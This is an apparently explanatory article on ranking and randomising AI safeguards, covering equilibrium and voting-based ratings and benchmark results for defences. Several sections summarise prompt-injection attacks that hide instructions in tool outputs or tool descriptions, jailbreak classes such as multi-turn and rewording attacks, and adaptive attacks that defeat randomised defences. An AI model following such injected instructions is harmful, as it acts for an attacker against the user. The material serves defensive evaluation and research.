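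A defender of the method can reply that options should tie when each covers another's weakness. A and B tie because the company needs both, and only information outside the table, such as cost or a forecast of which attacks will come, could justify preferring one. Ranking them by their weights in the mixture would be a mistake. As the first section showed, improving A against attack X makes the company use A less often, so a ranking by weight would penalise the improvement.

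The method may also give no weight to most of the data. In the Atari comparison, it used only four of the 54 games. Lanctot and colleagues found the same pattern in AgentBench, a benchmark that tests 25 language models in eight environments. The method gave web shopping 86.5 per cent of the weight, household tasks the rest, and the other six environments none. GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the resulting ranking, even though it had come first in every environment except web shopping.

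In safety testing, one strong attack can have this effect. Suppose testers find a class of attack, Z, of which filter A blocks 10 per cent, B 12 and C 8. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is then to use only Z, so the filters score 10, 12 and 8. Differences of 2 points on Z decide the ranking, and differences of up to 60 points on X no longer affect it. If Z takes an expert several months to carry out, few real attackers will use it, and a ranking based on it alone would be a poor guide to everyday protection.

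How serious this is depends on what the comparison is for. When tasks are just a sample of what users want, nobody is choosing the hardest ones to make the system fail, so there is little reason to assume an adversary. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call Nash averaging "a harsh master" and point out that it takes control of the weights away from the user. Safeguards may face a real adversary who looks for the weakest point, and then the assumption is reasonable as long as the attacks are about equally easy to carry out. If they aren't, the payoffs should include how hard each attack is for the attacker, and the game may no longer be zero-sum.

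The equilibrium also depends on the units of the scores. Every agent scores below −10,000 on the Atari game *Skiing*, so an equilibrium computed from raw scores would put all its weight on that game. Rescaling each game to run from 0 to 1 avoids this, but the scale then depends on the best and worst agents in the data. Block rates have a fixed scale, although equal percentages may not mean equal harm.

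Finally, the scores depend on what the testers included. When Lanctot and colleagues added human results and an agent that moves at random, humans replaced one of the four agents in the tie, and only one of the four games that had received weight still had any. Invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers copies and these were new entries. In the first section, the company discovered a class of attack that A blocks 20 per cent of the time, B 25 and C 50. Adding it changes the equilibrium scores of A, B and C from 60, 60 and 55 to 20, 25 and 50, which moves C from last place to first.

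Plain averages also depend on the tests, and usually on more of them. Adding a test changes a filter's average unless its result on that test equals its existing average. The equilibrium scores stay the same if the half-and-half mixture of A and B blocks more than 60 per cent of the new attack, because the attacker would have no reason to use that attack. A vendor therefore can't improve its filter's equilibrium score by adding easy tests. A later section discusses whether testers have found the attacks that matter.

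### Treating each attack as a voter

Lanctot and colleagues propose an alternative based on social choice theory, the study of voting rules. Each task, or each attack in a safety comparison, is treated as a voter, with its scores ranking the options from best to worst. A voting rule combines these rankings. Only the order within each column matters, so the columns don't need a common scale.

Voting theory offers several properties to choose from. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes, whenever there is one. It is clone-consistent if adding near-copies of an option does not affect whether that option or a different one wins. It is population-consistent if, whenever two separate sets of voters have winners in common, the combined set chooses from among those winners. Lanctot and colleagues compare the rules as follows:

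| Voting rule | Condorcet-consistent | Clone-consistent | Population-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, Borda | no | no | yes |
| Copeland, Kemeny-Young | yes | no | no |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

No rule without randomness can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent. Maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions by choosing a winner at random, with probabilities that again come from an equilibrium. The payoff for one option against another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. The filters P, Q and R in the previous section each beat the next on two attacks out of three, so the lottery gives each a probability of one third.

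On Atari, all nine voting rules in the study ranked Rainbow first, and only one agent's position relative to the others depended on the rule. The rules also worked on data too large for Nash averaging. Lanctot and colleagues took 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, ranked the players using most of the games, and used the rankings to predict the results of the rest. Copeland and two versions of approval voting had significantly smaller errors than Elo, while Borda had significantly larger ones.

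Duplicate attacks can still change the result of a vote, however. Suppose attack X ranks the filters A, C, B and attack Y ranks them B, C, A, so every pairwise vote is tied. If Y appears twice, B wins both of its pairwise votes by two to one, and every Condorcet-consistent rule selects it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes voting's protection against duplicates as one-sided, because voting rules can discount copies of a candidate (here, a filter), but ignoring copies of a vote (here, an attack's ranking) would defeat the purpose of voting.

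Lanctot and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a method that ignores copies of a task gives users no way to mark some tasks as more important. The disagreement is about what the number of tests means. The number is informative if ten columns represent ten kinds of attack that the company sees every week, but not if they represent one attack that the testers divided into ten categories. In the second case, a company using a voting rule has to merge the columns by hand.

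Voting also ignores how much better one option is than another. A filter that blocks 80 per cent of an attack gets the same vote whether its rival blocks 79 per cent or none. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a maximal lottery can favour language models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. The paper proposes robust lotteries, which maximise the worst-case result over plausible changes in the mix of preferences. For a company worried that its attackers will change, this is closer to the guarantee than to a majority vote.

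Even the protection against copied candidates may weaken in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which the ranking was estimated as results came in. Adding a copy of one of the eight agents generally increased the errors in ranking the original eight. Ranked pairs is clone-consistent when all the votes are known, but that guarantee does not cover rankings estimated from incomplete data.

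### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Leaderboards for language models often compute Elo ratings from judgments of which of two models answered the same prompt better. In the natural game for these comparisons, two players each choose a model and a third chooses a prompt. Nash averaging is difficult to extend to this game because different equilibria can give the same model different scores, and computing even one Nash equilibrium may be impractical.

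*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by always playing one fixed option while the others follow the draw. An option's deviation rating is the average gain from switching to that option in this way. In equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the highest possible rating is zero.

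Many distributions meet the condition. The method finds one that minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings of the options with that gain and repeats the search for the rest. Each step is a linear program. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings are unique, that adding copies of an option doesn't change them and that no option rates below one it dominates. In the example with a strong and a weak filter, the weak filter rates 30 points below the strong one whether Y appears once or twice, because the search selects Y, the attack against which the weak filter does worst.

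They applied the method to August 2024 scores from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. In their game, each model player's payoff is its model's score minus the rival's, and the task player's payoff is the absolute difference between the two scores. Plain averages and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. Under the deviation ratings, four models tied for first place: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each had its own strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The models are now old, but the result shows that the method leaves specialists tied, whereas an average would rank them by how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains.

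Liu and colleagues tested whether their ratings resist manipulation. They compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in their equilibrium ratings even after 500 copies. Those ratings use a modified entropy that counts identical options as one. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary entropy instead, the copies did change the rankings.

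Before the researchers added copied prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to Elo's, differing by a place or two for a few models. The experiment is good evidence that the method resists copied prompts. It is poor evidence about which model was best, because the judge may have favoured its own answers, as the researchers acknowledge, and a small subset of the prompts heavily influenced the ratings.

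The choice of rating also affects what developers try to improve. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, developers repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models specialised in the skills most common among the prompts. Under equilibrium ratings, they improved across a wider range of skills, because a skill no longer distinguished the leading models once they were equally good at it.

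Marris and colleagues present the three-player game as an answer to the complaint that Nash averaging judges everything by the hardest tasks. A task that every model fails equally does not separate them, so the task player has no reason to choose it. This is sensible for a leaderboard but can be dangerous when comparing safeguards. In the example with attack Z, the filters block 10, 12 and 8 per cent of Z's inputs, and any two filters differ at least as much on X as on Z. The task player can therefore ignore Z, although about nine in ten of its inputs get through whichever filter the company installs.

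## Evidence that safety rankings change with the attack

The filter block rates in the earlier sections were invented. Researchers who test real language models usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Lower rates are therefore better, and a policy's guarantee is the highest rate in its row. The clearest evidence that rankings reverse comes from an experiment that changed only where the attack was placed.

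### One attack in two places

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, for instance to read messages or make payments. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same instruction in either a tool's output or the description that tells the agent what the tool does. They made 6,830 attack attempts against 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark with four suites of simulated tasks (banking, Slack, travel and workspace). They used an automatic check of the agent's actions and their effects to determine whether each attack had succeeded.

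The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 35 of these (44.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39.7 to 52.6 per cent) changed order when the instruction moved from the output to the description. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on one test is a very weak predictor of its rank on the other. Pairs changed order in every suite, from 38.5 per cent in travel to 57.7 per cent in workspace.

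Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time on average and attacks through descriptions 31.5 per cent, but which route was more successful depended on the model. Attacks on Google's Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through outputs and 74.6 per cent through descriptions, while the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. At least one of these two models appears in 19 of the 35 pairs that change order. Among the other 11 models, only 16 of 55 pairs (29 per cent) do.

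The headline figure compares two tests, each covering only one of the two places an attacker can use. If attackers can choose the place, a model should be judged by the worse of its two results. Ranking models by that result instead of by tool outputs alone changes the order of only 15 of the 78 pairs of models, because nine of the 13 models do worse when the attack is in tool outputs. Testing outputs alone understates a model's risk by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median is only 1.4.

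Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for most of the hidden risk. They also looked safest on tool outputs, where they were the only models with an attack success rate below 10 per cent, but both exceeded 10 per cent on descriptions. A company that chose its model by the usual test, on tool outputs, would therefore have picked one of the two models for which that test was most misleading.

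Sakib and colleagues tried both places on just five pairs of user task and attacker goal, then used whichever place had worked better. This recovered about 73 per cent of the risk that testing outputs alone had missed. Results for models from other companies did not help predict which place would work better.

### A game between two models

Suppose a company can use only Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, and sends each task to Gemini-3-Flash with probability p. Attacks through tool outputs then succeed 54.9 − 46.1p per cent of the time, and attacks through descriptions 6.8 + 67.8p per cent. As with the filters, the best p makes these two rates equal. That p is about 0.42, which caps expected attack success at about 35 per cent. Using only GPT-4.1, the better of the two on its own, caps it at 54.9 per cent. The attacker's equilibrium strategy uses tool outputs about 60 per cent of the time.

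Other models in the study do better than this mixture. The table gives averages over the four suites.

| Policy | Tool output | Tool description | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 | 54.9 |
| 42% Gemini-3-Flash, 58% GPT-4.1 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3 | 4.8 | 32.3 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
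| 49% GPT-5.4, 51% Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.8 |

No single model dominates both members of the original pair, which would require a rate of at most 8.8 per cent on outputs and 6.8 per cent on descriptions. But GPT-5.4 dominates Gemini-3-Flash, and Llama-3.3-70B dominates GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3B also each have lower rates than the mixture on both outputs and descriptions, so a company with access to any of the three has no security reason to mix the original pair.

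With all 13 models available, the best mixture uses GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B about equally and caps attack success at 16.7 per cent. Ministral-3B alone caps it at 19.8 per cent, the lowest cap of any single model, and has the same role here as filter C in the first section. Mixing therefore gains about 3 points instead of 19. That gain is no larger than one standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in Ministral-3B's result on descriptions, which rests on 25 to 70 attempts per suite, so these data don't show that mixing beats the best single model. Ministral-3B is also very small, and it may resist some attacks only because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions.

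The game also assumes that the attacker must choose one place, but someone who controls a tool can write in both its output and its description. Sakib and colleagues did not test the two attacks together. If a combined attack works at least as well as the better of the two single ones, it succeeds at least 74.6 per cent of the time against Gemini-3-Flash, 54.9 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 63 per cent against the mixture. GPT-4.1 alone might well be the better choice in that case, because mixing protects the company only if the attacker has to guess which place to use.

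The figures may not hold for other software either. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with four models and four scenarios, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 kept their opposite weaknesses. But attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 25 per cent of the time through outputs and 75 per cent through descriptions, the reverse of its pattern in the main study. A mixture that relied on Llama-3.3-70B to resist attacks through descriptions would have failed there.

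### Twenty-nine defences against nineteen attacks

A company more often chooses among defences for one model than among models. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 defences against 19 jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The model was Vicuna-7B, an old open-weight model with weak built-in protection, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the results form a complete payoff table.

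No defence is best in every column. Each of the four defences in the excerpt below has the lowest attack success rate of all 29 in one of the four columns shown. RA-LLM removes parts of a prompt and checks the rest. Backdoor Alignment trains the model to behave safely when a secret trigger is present. Prompt Guard is a classifier that screens prompts, and C-advipo trains the model on artificial attacks. The last two columns cover all 19 attacks, and all figures are percentages.

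| Defence | Multi-turn | Template search | Rewording | Translation | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-LLM | 5 | 52 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 52 |
| Backdoor Alignment | 41 | 19 | 43 | 21 | 16 | 43 |
| Prompt Guard | 50 | 69 | 40 | 1 | 22 | 69 |
| C-advipo | 1 | 36 | 40 | 19 | 25 | 55 |

Prompt Guard is best or tied for best against six attacks, more than any other defence, yet the template search succeeds against it 69 per cent of the time. Of the 29 defences, RA-LLM has the lowest average attack success rate, while Backdoor Alignment has the lowest worst-case rate, at 43 per cent. Sending 58 per cent of requests to a system with RA-LLM and the rest to one with Backdoor Alignment would lower the worst-case rate to 38 per cent. No mixture can lower it below 35 per cent, because the rewording attack succeeds at least that often against every defence.

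A company may not have to choose a single defence, because a check on prompts and a change in the model's training can operate together. The combination would be a new row in the table, and it might dominate both of its parts. Chen and colleagues recommend using several layers and built software that can combine defences, but their table covers only single defences. It shows that none of the 29 is best against every attack, but not whether some combination is.

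A defence can also be best in every column of a table of attack success rates but have drawbacks that the table omits. On three models in the banking suite, Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that withholds some tool descriptions from the agent. The success rate fell from 18.1 per cent to zero for attacks on outputs, and from 51.1 per cent to zero for attacks on descriptions. But the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 64.6 to 27.1 per cent. A later section includes such drawbacks in the payoffs.

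### Reversals that may be chance

A ranking reversal consists of two gaps in opposite directions, and either could be due to chance. In the two-place study, GPT-4o does better than GPT-4.1 on tool outputs (53.3 per cent to 54.9, where lower is better), and GPT-4.1 does better on descriptions (6.8 to 27.3). The pair counts as reversed, but the 1.6-point gap on tool outputs is far too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 35 reversed pairs, 18 have two gaps of more than 10 points each. Ten points is roughly twice the standard error of a difference between two of the less-tested models. The reversal between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 is well established within AgentDojo, since it appears in all four suites with gaps of at least 14 points.

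Safety rankings can appear to change with the attack even when one model may be best against every attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven smaller models on 50 prompts from each of five classes of attack. Llama-3-8B had the lowest overall rate of harmful answers, at 17.2 per cent. On disguised or encoded requests, however, it gave harmful answers to 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Google's Gemma2-9B. On hypothetical scenarios, Llama-3-8B did better, with 18 per cent to Gemma2-9B's 56. The 38-point gap is real, but the 8-point gap is only four prompts out of 50 and is smaller than its standard error. Llama-3-8B is best, or within chance error of the best, in all five classes, so the results are compatible with one model doing at least as well as every other against all of them.

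Defence comparisons often rest on even fewer prompts. In the same study, rewriting the user's prompt before passing it to Mistral-7B appeared to make the model less safe, but successful attacks rose only from 10 to 12 out of 20. Niloy and Rahaman consider this difference too small to support a strong claim. Many benchmarks don't give readers the information to judge this. In a review of 445 benchmark articles, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

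### Reversals that come from the judge

An attack's measured success rate can depend on how success is judged. In AgentDojo, a program can check whether the agent made the payment, but researchers mostly rely on automated judges to decide whether a plain-text answer is harmful. Chen and colleagues applied 19 judges to attacks on undefended Vicuna-7B. For one attack, the measured rate ranged from 2 to 98 per cent across the judges, with a standard deviation of 34 points.

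Some of that spread comes from judges that only look for fixed phrases, but general-purpose chat models also give different results when used as judges. Across ten of them, the measured success rate of that attack ranged from 96 to 98 per cent, while the rate for another attack, which appends optimised text to a prompt, ranged from 31 to 91 per cent. If a judge is equally lenient towards every defence, the order within a column stays the same, but the values in one column still shift relative to those in another, which changes the equilibrium mixture and any average.

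A judge distorts a safety ranking more when it is harsher on some options than on others. Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge that counted an answer as harmful unless it was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B was the least safe of the seven models, with an attack success rate of 40.8 per cent against 16.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B. A second judge, a language model that read the content, gave rates of 18.4 and 17.2 per cent respectively, which moved Llama-3.1-8B from last place to second.

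Much of the gap came from punctuation, because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and the first judge missed refusals that Llama-3.1-8B wrote with curly ones. At least 49 of the model's 102 supposed failures were refusals of this kind. The second judge may also be wrong, since the researchers had not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than it did. The researchers also scored all their defences with the first judge. The same prompt-rewriting defence cut measured attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 9 out of 20 to 1 out of 20, but some of that improvement may be a change in how the model worded its refusals.

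Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *SoK*, a larger comparison of 11 models, 20 attacks and nine defences, with three judges and 100 harmful prompts. One defence appeared to reduce harmful answers according to some judges and to increase them according to others. Among attack types, those that use a second language model to search for prompts seemed to have an advantage on the open-weight models, but leaving out one method reversed it.

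Even an accurate judge can give a misleading ranking. Hong and colleagues found that when an attack rewrote harmful requests, open-weight models went from a harmful answer to a harmless one on 20.3 per cent of prompts, compared with 4.2 per cent for models available only through a company's interface. In some cases the open-weight models had not understood the rewritten request. A weak model can therefore look safer than a strong one against complicated attacks and less safe against simple ones. This reversal would recur in a new sample, but it reflects the models' ability more than their protection against attacks, and it may disappear when the weak model improves.

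### Fixed attacks understate the risk

All of these tables use attacks that the researchers chose before they saw how each defence worked. An adaptive attacker designs its attack after studying the defence, which can make a large difference. The Go program KataGo, discussed earlier, learned to beat a known adversary almost every time, but a retrained version of that adversary still won nearly half its games.

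For language models, the studies above give only indirect estimates. Sakib and colleagues used one template for the hidden instruction in their main experiment. Removing one component of the template raised the success rate of attacks through tool descriptions from 42.2 to 58.3 per cent on a subset of models. An attacker who had tried a few variants would have found the stronger one, so the main experiment's figures are probably too low for those models.

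Chen and colleagues included their own attack agent, which changes its approach over several turns. Against nine closed models it succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent for the other 14 attacks, and it was the most successful attack on seven of the nine. This suggests that an average over published attacks is a poor estimate of what a persistent attacker can achieve. It is not a controlled comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, however, because some of the other 14 also refine their prompts, and the agent adapts to the model's replies but was not designed to beat a particular defence.

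The rankings could change if attackers adapted to each defence. RA-LLM holds the multi-turn agent to 5 per cent, but nobody in that experiment redesigned the agent to get past it. If a redesigned attack beat RA-LLM and failed against C-advipo, that would add a reversal to the table. If redesigned attacks beat all 29 defences about equally often, the present reversals would hardly matter, because an attacker would not use the attacks that produce them.

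### What would show that no option dominates

Researchers can show that no option dominates all the others by showing that each does worse than some other option against at least one attack. They don't need to establish the whole ranking. In the two-place study, GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through tool outputs and every other model failed on some, so only GPT-5.4 could dominate the rest. But against attacks through descriptions, Llama-3.3-70B beats GPT-5.4 in all four suites, by about 25 points overall, or nearly nine standard errors. No model therefore dominates on that benchmark with that instruction.

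A comparable result for defences would require more prompts than most studies use. With 100 prompts per cell and success rates near one half, the difference between two defences has a margin of error of about 14 points. Detecting a true gap of 10 points with 80 per cent probability takes about 400 prompts for each defence, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. With 29 defences, the lowest score in a column also tends to be partly due to chance, so researchers should pick the apparent winner on one set of prompts and confirm it on another.

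The company would need to check the judge against human labels separately for each defence, because a defence can change how a model words its refusals. It would also need to test each defence against attackers who had studied it, allow the same number of attempts each time, and add rows to the table for defences used together. If every defence or combination still did clearly worse than another against some attack, the company would have good evidence that it has to decide which attacks matter most.

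## Randomising between defences

The company in the first section blocked 60 per cent of attacks by choosing filter A or filter B at random for each request, while its best single filter guaranteed only 55 per cent. Researchers have studied this kind of gain most closely in image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "lorry". An attacker makes the classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Accuracy under attack, the share of attacked pictures that still get the right label, corresponds to a filter's block rate.

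### Why a random choice can help

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gain from randomising with inputs on a line. Half the inputs lie at 0 and belong to the negative class. The rest belong to the positive class and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier labels everything left of −1/2 positive, another labels everything right of 1/2 positive, and each labels the rest negative.

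Each classifier mislabels a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. For example, the attacker fools the left-hand classifier by moving the inputs at 0 to −1 and those at −1 to 0, and the classifier already mislabels those at +1. Suppose the defender instead tosses a coin for each input to decide which classifier labels it. Moving an input from 0 to −1 fools only the left-hand classifier, and moving it to +1 fools only the right-hand one, so these attacks work half the time. The attacker can still move every positive input to 0, where both classifiers mislabel it. The error rate under attack therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

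If the attacker always moved the inputs at 0 to +1, the defender could use the left-hand classifier every time and cut the error rate to 1/2. The attacker should therefore toss a coin too, so that neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Meunier and colleagues prove that when both sides may randomise, the game has at least an approximate equilibrium under mild conditions on how errors are scored.

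The exact condition for a gain comes from Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. They show that

error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap,

where all errors are error rates under attack. The gap at a given input is the chance that the draw picks a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change, minus the best chance of fooling the drawn classifier with any one change. At 0 in the example, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the positive inputs it is zero, because one move fools both classifiers. The average gap is 1/4, which accounts for the whole fall from 1 to 3/4.

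The gap is positive only where an attacker could fool several classifiers separately but not all of them with the same change. The mixture beats its best classifier only if the average gap is larger than the error added by sometimes using worse ones. Suppose that an attacker can fool one classifier on 50 per cent of inputs and another on 60 per cent, and the defender chooses evenly between them. The average error is 55 per cent, so the average gap must exceed 5 points. If, on 20 per cent of inputs, each classifier can be fooled but no single change fools both, the gap is 10 points and the mixture's error is 45 per cent. If that happens on only 8 per cent of inputs, the error is 51 per cent, and the defender should use the better classifier alone.

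### A gain that a better attack removed

The case for randomised classifiers began a year before Meunier and colleagues' paper, with *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). The paper studies an attacker who incurs a small penalty, either for each input changed or for the size of the change. Such an attacker changes only inputs near the boundary between two classes, because no permitted change would move the others across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip along the boundary, after which the original attack is no longer the best one. The paper proves that this game has no equilibrium without randomisation, and that for every deterministic classifier some mixture has a better worst-case guarantee.

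They then built a mixture of two neural networks, training one on attacks against the other, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. Under a strong attack, the mixture kept 55 per cent accuracy, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, overturned that result by finding a flaw in the attack that Pinot and colleagues had used for testing. The attack targeted the average of the two networks' losses. For simple linear classifiers, they prove that this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that the defender never uses, and a change that fools the average may fool neither of the actual classifiers. They designed an attack for randomised mixtures and repeated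 the comparison. With one type of network, the mixture's accuracy fell from 61.1 per cent under the old attack to 40.7 per cent under the new one, below the 45.7 per cent of a single network with adversarial training. The single network was also more accurate in all the other combinations of network, data set and limit on pixel changes that they report, 16 in total.

Using the stronger network about 90 per cent of the time had seemed best under the old attack, but under the new attack it was best to use it all the time.

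Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks from another research group. Each kept about 87 per cent accuracy against attacks made for either of the other two, but none against attacks made for itself. A payoff table with one column for each of these attacks has an equilibrium in which the defender uses each network a third of the time, with a value of two thirds of 87, or 58 per cent. The measured accuracy of this mixture was 43 per cent under the old attack and 15 per cent under the new one. The table overestimates accuracy because it has no column for an attack aimed at all three networks together.

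These results are consistent with the theory, because the gap shrinks when a single change can fool several members. But they show that weak attacks make the gap look larger than it is, so a mixture needs tougher testing than its members do. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) later revisits when such mixtures are useful.

### Game Theoretic Mixed Experts

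In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) included attacks on pairs of defences in their payoff table from the start. They used seven defences on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures. Some defences used adversarial training, and others transformed each picture at random before labelling it. They expected a gain from mixing defences because attacks made for one defence worked on another only 21.6 per cent of the time on average.

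The attacker in their game knows every defence in detail but not which one will be drawn. On CIFAR-10 they made 28 attacks, one for each defence and one for each pair of defences, then added 21 versions of the pair attacks intended to get past detectors. Each entry in the table is a defence's accuracy against one attack. The linear program from the first section then gives the best mixture of defences.

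They also added the unmodified picture as an "attack", so the guarantee covers ordinary accuracy too. This matters most for defences that may reject a picture as suspicious. A rejected attack counts as a failed one, so without the extra column a defence that rejected every picture would have a perfect score.

The equilibrium on CIFAR-10 gives some weight to defences that look useless on their own. One of the seven defences is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. Its accuracy is zero against the attack designed for it, but the equilibrium uses it 27 per cent of the time because it labels more than half of the pictures correctly under every attack aimed at other defences.

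Rathbun and colleagues tested three versions. The first draws one defence at random. The second draws a group of defences at random, and the group votes on the label. The third works like the second but rejects the picture if labels tie for the most votes, so a group of two rejects any picture on which its members disagree. The table shows the best variant of each version, with its lowest accuracy under any attack and its accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures.

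| Defence | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, unmodified | Tiny ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single defence | 45% | 82% | 11% |
| One defence at random | 56.4% | 86% | 22.4% |
| Voting group at random | 62.9% | 93.7% | 24.5% |
| Voting group with rejection | 82.3% | 82.9% | 57.4% |

Rathbun and colleagues summarise the version without rejection as achieving 63 per cent under attack and 96.2 per cent on unmodified pictures, but these figures come from different voting rules. The rule that reached 96.2 per cent kept 61.2 per cent under attack. Compared with that rule, rejection lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by about 13 points. With rejection, the CIFAR-10 figures for attacked and unmodified pictures are almost equal. One would expect this if unmodified pictures had become one of the worst columns, since lowering accuracy on them further would not improve the program's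 worst-case result.

Choosing a defence at random, alone, raised accuracy under attack by 11.4 points on each data set. That is less than a third of the total gain on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on Tiny ImageNet. Rejection accounts for most of the rest. Part of the 11.4 points depends on the equilibrium weights, because choosing among the defences with equal probabilities gave 51.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 18 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, roughly 4 to 5 points less than with those weights.

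Rathbun and colleagues computed the mixtures from 800 pictures per attack and tested them on 200 others. In a further check, predicted and measured accuracy differed by only 1.7 points on average. The guarantee therefore seems to hold for new pictures, but there is much less reason to expect it to hold for new attacks. In one of their own experiments, changing the ordinary pair attack to take account of the rejection rule cut the accuracy of a simple two-network detector from 60.4 to 10.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 85.3 per cent to zero on Tiny ImageNet.

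No attack in the table targets more than two defences at once, because the method for building joint attacks worked poorly against three. The best voting variant on CIFAR-10 uses groups of up to four, so the experiment never tested it against an attack aimed at the whole group. Dbouk and Shanbhag's result for three networks shows how far accuracy can fall when someone finds such an attack.

### Doing without the draw

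Much of the gain in those experiments came from combining classifiers, which doesn't require a random choice. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that with two classes, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well under attack. The counterpart labels an input positive when the mixture's probability of doing so is above a fixed threshold. The mixture's error rate is the average of the error rates for all thresholds between 0 and 1, so at least one threshold must do at least as well as the mixture.

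In the example on the line, the mixture gives a positive label with probability 1/2 at −1 and +1 and with probability zero at 0. A threshold below 1/2 produces a classifier that the attacker always fools. A threshold of 1/2 or more produces a classifier that labels everything negative and so gets half of the inputs right whatever the attacker does. Under attack, the two classifiers' error rates of 1 and 1/2 average to the mixture's error rate of 3/4, but the defender can choose the better threshold. However, the better classifier also gets half of the inputs wrong when nobody attacks, compared with a quarter for the mixture.

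Pinot and colleagues' theorem, that some mixture beats any deterministic classifier, also concerns two classes. The results are compatible because they assume different attackers. An attacker who is penalised for every change may not make one that works only half the time, so drawing a classifier at random has a deterrent effect that it lacks when changes carry no penalty. The threshold classifier has to run every member on each input, whereas a random draw runs only one.

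With three or more classes, randomising can beat every deterministic classifier even when the attacker faces no penalty for changing the input. Suppose there are three pictures, of a cat, a dog and a fox, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier gives each blurred picture a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two animals. A picture is safe only if both of its blurred versions are labelled correctly. Since any two animals share a blurred picture, at most one of the three can be safe, and the error rate is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels is right half the time for every animal, so its error rate is 1/2.

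In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study problems with more than two classes, whereas most earlier theory had covered only two. They conclude that randomisation can play a crucial role in the multiclass case, so a vote among classifiers may not always do as well there as drawing one at random.

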